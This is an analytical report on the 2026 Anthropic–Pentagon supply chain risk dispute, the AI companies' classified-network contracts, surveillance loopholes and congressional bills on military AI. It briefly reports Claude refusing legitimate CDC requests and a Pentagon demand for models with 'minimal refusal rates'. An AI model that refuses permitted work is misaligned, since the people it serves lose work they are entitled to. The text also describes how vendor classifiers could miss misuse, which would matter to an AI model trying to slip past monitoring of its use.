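| What evidence | Only distrust of Anthropic, which she found insufficient | Trained restrictions, possible updates, past refusals and the dispute over an operation abroad |

The two courts answered the definitional question differently because the statutes differ. They did not disagree about Anthropic's intentions. National Law Review reports that the majority thought Judge Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, and Katsas distinguished her ruling because the words "adversary" and "subvert" imply hostility. If Katsas was right about section 4713, a judge could apply both statutes to these facts and reach both results without contradiction.

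Differences between the statutes explain much less of the disagreement about milder measures, because their requirements on this point are nearly the same. Judge Lin looked for alternatives Michael had failed to consider, while the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break. The definitions may still account for some of the disagreement. Only complete removal eliminates the risk that a supplier might ever train its model to refuse a military task, but almost any measure will look excessive if the danger is sabotage, for which Judge Lin found no evidence.

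The courts' attitudes to the evidence explain most of the rest. Katsas and Rao, who formed the majority, appear to have interpreted "manipulate" for themselves rather than deferring to Hegseth. But once they had chosen a broad meaning, the remaining questions were ones that judges usually leave to the military: how serious the risk was, how quickly the Pentagon had to act and which remedy it needed. The broad definition covers nearly any supplier of AI, and deference makes it hard for that supplier to show that its exclusion was unnecessary.

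Under Henderson's reading, a court might still have deferred to Hegseth if he predicted sabotage on incomplete evidence. But he would have had to predict conduct that was subversive or deceptive, and Anthropic could have answered that nobody had found any sign of such conduct.

### A model that refuses to help with biological weapons

The majority's rule covers a safety measure that almost everybody supports. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse help with making biological weapons, publishes the policy and tells the Pentagon about it before selling the model. Under the majority's definition, the developer has manipulated the model's design to deny a function, regardless of its good motive and openness. The first example Katsas gave of the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude was the model's refusal to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

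The Pentagon still could not exclude the developer on the definition alone, because Section 4713 also requires a written determination that exclusion is necessary to protect national security. The United States has banned biological weapons by treaty and statute, so a developer that refuses to help make one denies the military nothing it could lawfully have. A secretary would have great difficulty defending a claim that such a refusal endangers national security, even before deferential judges.

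However, refusals are rarely so precise. A model trained not to help with biological weapons may also refuse questions from a military laboratory developing a vaccine or a detector. The developer would probably want to fix this, as Anthropic did after Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the majority counted past refusals against Anthropic even though it had resolved them. A secretary could argue that a model that once blocked defensive research may do so again during an outbreak.

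The majority's holdings about Claude don't settle whether that argument would succeed. In the record before the judges, a supplier had also rejected an essential contract term and, as they saw it, disputed the use of its product in an operation. A later panel could treat those facts as necessary and refuse to uphold an exclusion based only on a safety refusal. It could also start from the broad definition, accept the secretary's view of the danger and uphold the exclusion. The developer would not know which approach to expect when deciding how to train its model.

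The developer would be much safer under Judge Lin's reading of section 3252 or Henderson's reading of section 4713, because officials would need some reason to suspect hostility or deception. They could still refuse to buy the model.

The same problem affects ordinary software companies. National Law Review points out that a company able to cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" its product. The statute's other requirements should protect most of these companies, because officials would have to explain why a routine billing practice threatened national security. The commentary is an inference about future cases, and the Pentagon has an interest in keeping willing suppliers. Still, a supplier has less protection if it relies on the secretary's restraint than if its conduct falls outside the statute.

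### Consequences for contractors

The ruling did not change the California judgment, but in practice it may bring back some of the effects Judge Lin tried to prevent. National Law Review explains that the ban reaches contractors partly through a standard procurement clause, which prohibits using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract".

That phrase is hard to apply to general business software. A contractor might, for example, use Claude in a payroll system for staff who work on both military and civilian projects. The court had noted in April that the Pentagon did not forbid contractors from using Claude in work for other customers. But a company that cannot separate the two kinds of work may find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether, and National Law Review expects some to do so. Hegseth's unlawful ban on all commercial dealings would have required contractors to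 do the same.

CCIA complains about this uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its criticism was to be expected, because the association represents computer and communications companies and had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. It also speaks for companies that would have to comply with a similar exclusion.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider its ruling, or all of the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case together (en banc). A majority of those judges must agree to rehear it. They seldom do so merely to correct a mistake, and usually look for a conflict between decisions or a question of exceptional importance.

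Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's objection that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the required notice, that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own due process decisions, and that the judges had ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the secretary now has "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

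That warning is somewhat overstated, since the secretary must still make written findings that a court can review. It is more accurate about the definition, which now excludes very few AI suppliers.

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic before the panel, from groups that included retired military officers, former judges, civil liberties organisations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Rozenshtein, the law professor who had analysed Hegseth's threat under the Defense Production Act, filed one of them. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief for the government. The number of briefs is a poor guide to the law and did not persuade the majority, but it does show that the case worried people with little stake in Anthropic's revenue.

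The government answered on 18 November, telling the full court that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This argument is reasonable to the extent that few suppliers will be in a public dispute with the Pentagon during a war while their model is on its classified systems. But the three judges had said in April that the case raised novel and difficult questions with almost no precedent, and the majority's definition does not depend on any of those unusual facts. If the court denies rehearing because it accepts the government's narrow account, future suppliers may at least be able to cite that account against the Pentagon.

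In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are too few to support a strong forecast, and the full court had not announced a decision when he wrote.

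A decision to rehear the case would not by itself put Claude back in the Pentagon's supply chain, because the court has never suspended the exclusion. If the full court later adopted Henderson's reading, Hegseth would need evidence of subversion or deception to exclude Anthropic under section 4713. If it ruled only that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, the Pentagon could hold one and exclude the company again.

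## The military contracts that other AI companies accepted

When Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing in October 2026, eight other technology companies already had agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three of those companies, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

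The fullest evidence about those contracts comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained, many of them heavily redacted. Besides selling software, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of future models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its operations and the threats it faced.

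### What the companies agreed in 2026

On 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, a defence official confirmed that xAI would let the military use Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Claude had been the only model on those systems. *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* (Abdullahi, 2026) quotes Axios as reporting that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

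OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, and Google amended its existing contract two months later. On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which by then included xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Oracle joined the list a few hours after the others, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

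The May agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 is for information classified up to secret and Level 7 is for more sensitive material. The military uses its classified networks for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

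| Company | Date in 2026 | Terms of use | Evidence for the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 23 February (reported) | "All lawful use" | Press account |
| OpenAI | 27 February; new clauses published 2 March | "All lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and weapons | Contract excerpts published by OpenAI |
| Google | 27 April | "Any lawful government purpose", with some language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Press account from an anonymous source |
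| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | Pentagon announcement |

Any comparison between the companies therefore relies on part of one contract and, for the others, on leaks and press releases. In her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given lawmakers no details beyond the lawful use standard. She asked Hegseth for the full text of the contracts and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms. The papers released to The Intercept by September included OpenAI's contract for classified networks, but not those of its rivals.

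### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its deal a few hours after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". The company said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer and to try to settle with Anthropic. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the supply chain risk designation.

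OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a social credit system. The contract language it quoted was looser. The Pentagon could use the model "for all lawful purposes". The ban on using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" applied only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

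Altman also chose a looser public principle than Anthropic's. He spoke of human responsibility for the use of force, while Anthropic wanted human oversight of weapons. The Decoder points out that a person can bear responsibility after a weapon fires without having approved the shot.

TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reported that critics soon noticed the contract left room for mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI published two new clauses. In the first, the parties agreed that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon accepted that this prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

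OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. This assurance appears in the company's summary but not in the contract language it quoted. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he was "not confident in the language at all". He noted that excluding these agencies would seem to keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work during a war. Carson is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point is a good reason to expect the Pentagon to ask for a new agreement.

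OpenAI argues that its technical controls protect its red lines better than Anthropic's contract did. The model runs only in the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install it on a drone. OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around the model, and says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. Engineers with security clearances work with government staff, and cleared safety researchers help improve the system. Anthropic could not read prompts or block requests after it delivered Claude Gov, so OpenAI's arrangement is an improvement if it works as described.

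The staffing safeguard may be weaker than it sounds. According to the contract papers, the embedded engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and they can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. An engineer there might notice misuse, but his main job is to make the product useful to the commander. The amendment of 27 February also has a section on "System Oversight" that may give OpenAI more authority, but the government redacted all of it.

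*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after the company objected. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that this was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. It is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI's account is correct.

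The same papers suggest that OpenAI agreed to some version of this amendment on 6 February, three weeks before Anthropic's exclusion. The Pentagon was therefore expanding its work with OpenAI before its talks with Anthropic collapsed.

A demand for fewer refusals is not necessarily sinister, since Anthropic had also made Claude Gov refuse less than its commercial models. But if the demand covered requests that OpenAI considered dangerous, it would undermine the company's claim to control its own safeguards.

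### Limits tied to existing law

Anthropic's two restrictions would have barred the Pentagon from using Claude for certain purposes even if the law allowed them. Much of the language OpenAI first published forbids only what some law or policy already forbids, so the contract lets the Pentagon do more whenever those rules loosen.

The difference matters most for weapons. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and as Warren notes, no statute bans the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon decided that a general's approval of a mission was enough human judgment, OpenAI's clause would allow a model to choose targets during that mission, but Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous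 warfare would probably forbid it.

OpenAI answers that its model runs only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The cloud restriction is a useful obstacle, especially where an enemy can jam communications. But a weapon with a reliable data link could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre, so the restriction does not rule out every autonomous weapon.

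OpenAI also says its limits would still apply if the rules changed, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can fix the law in this way. The published contract text only modestly supports OpenAI's claim. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The wording on human control has no date, and "applicable law" would ordinarily mean the law in force when somebody uses the model.

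If a later secretary weakened the directive, the Pentagon could argue that the contractual limit had weakened with it. OpenAI could cite its own public explanation in response, but one party's statement after signing is poor evidence of what both agreed. An unpublished clause may settle whether the limit changes with the directive.

Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. People whom the military watches illegally may never find out, or may be unable to sue. A supplier that learned of the violation could treat it as a breach and withdraw its model.

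### Location data bought from a broker

A Pentagon office could buy a year of phone location records for an American city from a data broker, then ask a model to find every phone present at three recent protests and work out where each owner sleeps. This is plausible because, according to Warren, the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information.

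An any-lawful-use clause does not clearly forbid this search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether agencies may buy similar records on the open market, and government lawyers have argued that they may. The terms that the press reported for xAI and the Pentagon's phrase "lawful operational use" would therefore give the protesters little protection.

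The intelligence activities clause in OpenAI's original contract required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and department directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". This requirement might stop the search if the protests had no foreign connection. But an official could claim a foreign purpose by saying he suspected foreign funding, or describe the work as protecting a nearby base instead of gathering intelligence.

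The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of private information would be even easier to get around. The office could adopt a rule about who may run searches and then call the monitoring constrained. It could also argue that records anyone can buy are not private.

Another original clause limited domestic law enforcement to what the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit. That act restricts the use of the military to enforce civilian law. The clause might prevent the office from helping police arrest the protesters, but not from compiling a list of them for its own use.

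The language of 2 March does forbid the search, because the office would be deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data. Government lawyers might reply that any lawful tracking is still permitted, because the new language begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". But that reading would give the words about purchased data almost no effect, and courts usually avoid such readings. OpenAI therefore seems to have obtained something close to an independent ban on this use.

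The ban still has gaps. If the office bought the same records to follow foreign visitors, it would also receive records of Americans' movements and could say it was not tracking them deliberately. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its contracts allow such incidental surveillance. The office might also argue that records without names are not "identifiable". That argument would be weak, because a phone's location at night usually reveals its owner's address.

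Google's reported language is much less protective. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports, citing an anonymous source, that under the deal Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If that condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the office could satisfy it by having an officer supervise the search. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, dismissed the terms as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

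Anthropic's restriction would cover the search only if tracking the protesters in one city counts as mass surveillance. OpenAI's new language has no such threshold, so it may be stricter than the term the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic.

OpenAI published that language on the day Michael finished his memorandum, which called Anthropic a supply chain risk partly because it insisted on terms stricter than the law. The Pentagon could say it treated the companies differently because it saw OpenAI's clause as a restatement of existing law. OpenAI wrote that officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But if such a promise was harmless to the military, it is harder to see why officials could not make a similar one to Anthropic. Warren asked Hegseth whether any company had received terms that he had not offered Anthropic.

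### Detecting and enforcing a breach

The protesters would probably never learn about the search, and a court would not hear their case on suspicion alone. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and others who sued could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

The Pentagon's inspector general and congressional committees can obtain classified information, so they are better placed to find a breach. But Congress cannot check whether officials are following a contract it has not read. The inspector general could read it but would need a reason to look at this office among the many that use AI.

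OpenAI may be able to detect some misuse itself, because it can run classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk. In the location example, however, the classifier might receive only a table of device numbers and coordinates, with a request to find the devices that appeared in three places. Without information about where the records came from, it could not distinguish American protesters from foreign soldiers. An engineer with a security clearance who worked on that project could learn more, but could not tell the press or any OpenAI executive without the necessary clearance.

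OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it did discover a breach. It might also claim damages, but it would struggle to put a price on harm suffered mainly by the protesters. Courts that hear contract claims against the federal government usually award money rather than order an agency to stop. Termination would prevent further misuse of OpenAI's own model, but the company would lose its military business and the Pentagon would keep whatever it had already learned.

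The D.C. Circuit's September ruling makes any attempt at enforcement riskier. The majority treated a disagreement over one military operation as evidence against Anthropic, and its broad definition of manipulation seems to cover a filter that blocks requests. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon accepted its safety stack in the contract, but the Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's two restrictions before objecting to them.

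Google appears to have kept less control than OpenAI. Axios, citing The Information, reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Its contract reportedly gives it no veto over how the Pentagon uses the model. If the Pentagon ran the location search on Gemini, Google would apparently have no clear contractual ban to invoke and no right to block the request.

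### Google and Project Maven

Google had once given up a military contract because its employees objected. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to speed up its use of AI, beginning with software that finds objects in drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's role in the project, and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

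The protest changed what Google did, but other companies took over the work. The Maven Smart System grew into the platform on which the military used Claude during the war with Iran. According to court filings from June 2026, the military also used a government version of Grok on Maven in that war.

Google could also remove its principles easily, because no customer, regulator or court had to agree. It dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance in 2025, a reversal that The Intercept describes. That July Google received its $200 million contract, and in December Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced newer versions of Gemini for its AI portal on 27 April 2026.

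The same day, more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. News of the deal broke within hours. The number of signatures later passed 600, including those of more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract on 28 April, according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026). Google said publicly that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

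Google's employees had less leverage than in 2018. Google no longer had a published ban on weapons that they could accuse it of breaking. OpenAI and xAI had also already signed, so the Pentagon would still have had two suppliers if Google had refused. Some employees of Google and OpenAI instead supported Anthropic in court, where judges could at least rule on the government's conduct.

In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can decide on its own not to build a weapon, but it has much less control over how the military uses a general-purpose model that can be applied to thousands of tasks. Google's contract reportedly leaves most decisions about those uses to the Pentagon.

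### Competition or influence from inside

Competition weakened Anthropic's position. Its refusal mattered most while Claude was the only model on classified networks, which ended when xAI joined them the day before the ultimatum. Warren cites a New York Times report that defence officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer everyone the same terms it received, but two months later Google reportedly accepted terms that gave it less control than OpenAI had. Either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same protections, or Google did not insist on them.

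But the Pentagon had good reason to want several suppliers, whatever their terms. Michael called its reliance on Claude alone a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said of the Google deal that avoiding dependence on one company was a priority. Officials would probably have brought in Anthropic's rivals even without the dispute.

OpenAI's best evidence that working with the Pentagon gives it influence is the language of 2 March, which an excluded company could not have negotiated. If OpenAI's account of the "minimal refusal rates" clause is correct, it also persuaded the Pentagon to drop a demand. OpenAI's engineers can raise problems before a system goes into use, and the Pentagon planned a working group in which AI developers would discuss privacy and other policy questions.

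Public pressure may partly explain the new language. Uninstalls of ChatGPT from users' phones rose by nearly 300 per cent in the days after the announcement, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to go back and ask for more, and the Pentagon, which had just lost one supplier, had good reason to avoid losing another. Other companies may have less bargaining power now that the Pentagon has eight suppliers to choose from.

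A company can also advise the Pentagon, but officials are free to ignore the advice. They would need the company's consent to remove a restriction from its contract. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that developers have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products. They may warn about distant dangers more readily than about faults that could lose them a sale.

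The case for influence is fairly good on surveillance, because OpenAI obtained a specific written limit. It is weak on weapons, because none of the eight companies has published a contractual ban on autonomous weapons that would apply even where law and policy allow them.

OpenAI's surveillance clause also covers only OpenAI's models. An office barred from using them to search the broker's records could try Gemini or Grok on the same network, and the Pentagon would need only one supplier whose terms allowed the search.

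## Congress and the question of who should set the limits

A statute could close the gaps between companies' contracts, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever model an office used. Congress had passed no such statute when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. At a Senate hearing early in 2026, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told Pentagon nominees that they had "really no law" on the use of AI. Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill* quotes her as adding, "That's not your fault. That's on us." This was a slight exaggeration, since some law does apply to military AI, but the Pentagon and the president can rewrite many of the more specific rules.

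### The present rules and who can change them

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before troops use them. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the testing was realistic and that lawyers have examined the weapon. Some weapons are exempt, including those that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military needs a weapon urgently.

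The law of war also applies. It forbids attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the weapon, but it does not clearly require a person to make each decision to fire. Senator Warren noted that no statute bans autonomous weapons.

More rules restrict surveillance, and several are statutes. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order to intercept the communications of someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records the government may keep on how Americans use their free speech rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. Intelligence agencies also follow Executive Order 12333 and procedures on what they may collect about Americans and how long they may keep it.

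| Rule | What it restricts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | The secretary of defence, who must tell Congress within 30 days |
| Executive Order 12333 | Intelligence collection | The president |
| Pentagon intelligence procedures | Handling of information about Americans | The secretary, with the attorney general's approval |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Privacy Act | Interception and government files | Congress |
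| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches | Nobody without a constitutional amendment, though courts decide what counts as a search |

None of these rules clearly stops an agency from buying location records that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies from doing this, but the Senate never voted on it.

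The executive is already using its power over the weapons rules. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave Hegseth 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. Michael had told a Senate subcommittee in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He mentioned lessons from the war with Iran and a planned space interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the hearing, also doubted that the directive suited the pace of change. The Pentagon wanted to raise its autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

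Michael has a point about speed, since Congress can't be expected to pass a law for each new interceptor. But the same power that lets a secretary quickly revise the rules for missile defence would also let them quickly loosen the rules for weapons aimed at people.

### The bills of 2026

Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. Her office said in *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) that the bill would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. Responsible Statecraft quotes looser wording from the bill, which forbids such killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Like the directive's wording, that might not require a person to approve each shot.

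On 2 June, Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed stricter limits. Her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026) describes a general ban on autonomous weapons, with exceptions for non-lethal systems, semi-autonomous systems and supervised local defence, such as intercepting missiles. The bill would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to track or analyse individual Americans in the United States, except for cybersecurity and force protection. The force protection exception could matter a great deal, because an officer could describe surveilling protesters near a base as protecting the troops inside.

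Two more Senate bills followed within a week. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrats on defence spending and defence policy, introduced theirs on 8 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee largely adopted the Coons-Reed language in its annual defence bill and added substantial parts of Kelly's bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

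Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would bar the Pentagon from using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and from using autonomous weapons to kill "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to cover purchased data. However, the same sentence makes an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If buying and analysing the records is already lawful, the government could argue that it remains lawful.

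The bill also leaves some of the wording on weapons vague. It divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels based on how dangerous a failure would be, not on how much a person must do. The committee's version is more specific. It requires that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the military keep records of how it selected targets. The Arms Control Association still concludes that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons, because the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

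On 17 July, House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett proposed that every intentionally lethal use of an AI weapon be subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The word "or" would let the Pentagon choose oversight without approval. Another provision, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), goes beyond Anthropic's two restrictions. It would require commanders, for five years, to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI.

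Coons and Reed presented their bill as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies", according to Coons's office in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026). But the bill does not amend section 3252 or section 4713, so a secretary could obey every limit in it and still designate an American supplier that asked for a stricter one. Slotkin's and Gillibrand's offices list no changes to either section in the summaries of their own bills.

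### Votes and status in December

The Senate committee approved its whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June. The vote is a poor measure of support for the AI limits, because members were also voting on a budget of more than a trillion dollars. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Kelly voted against the bill despite its AI provisions, citing its cost. The Republican majority's acceptance of the limits into the base text, the draft members start from, is better evidence of support. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that controversial language would not have got that far.

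The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206. The House bill would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate bill, which included the limits that members of their own party had written. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's cost.

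Congress had still not enacted a defence bill at the start of December. Committee staff had been negotiating a compromise in November, and both versions of the bill will expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. On 3 December the Pentagon published a plan to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by the following October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

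Democrats won both chambers in November, which puts Reed in line to chair the Senate committee. He could bring the limits back in 2027, possibly in a stronger form. But Trump could veto them, and Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds required to override him. By mid-November they had secured 255 of 435 seats in the House and, with allied independents, 55 of 100 in the Senate.

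### The case for elected officials

Hegseth, Michael and Thayer have all argued that a vendor should not restrict lawful military uses. Thayer's version is the most persuasive because he concedes the most to Anthropic. The argument does not depend on whether a particular company has good values. Someone who is glad that Amodei refused to support mass surveillance may dislike the next executive's refusal. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukrainian voters had no way to remove him, whether or not he was right.

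Officials also know things that a vendor does not, such as what an enemy is about to do and which other weapons are available.

Trump made this argument into policy in his June memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a concern about relying too much on contractors with their own agendas. According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), the memorandum bars vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. A company could accept that rule and still limit how the government uses its AI. The memorandum's rule on contracts leaves less room for such limits, but accounts of it differ. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. MeriTalk says only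 that agencies "may" terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's aims.

But "elected officials" can mean the president or Congress, and the argument is stronger for Congress. Hegseth and Michael were appointed. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and members debate most of those rules in public. The memorandum, by contrast, places accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Voters can punish a president for misusing AI only if they find out about it. The democratic argument is therefore a good reason for Congress to set the limits, but a weaker reason to let the Pentagon do whatever Congress has not yet considered.

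### Three replies on behalf of developers

The simplest reply is that a company may decline to sell to the government without overruling it, just as a citizen may decline to work for it. This reply was weaker when Claude was the only model on classified networks, but the Pentagon now has eight other suppliers.

Developers also know how their models fail, which is a clearer reason to have them warn officials than to give them a veto. Congress could require them to share what they know. Gillibrand's bill would make contractors report vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour in their most advanced models within seven days of finding that the problem is material. Officials would then have the developer's knowledge and still make the decision themselves.

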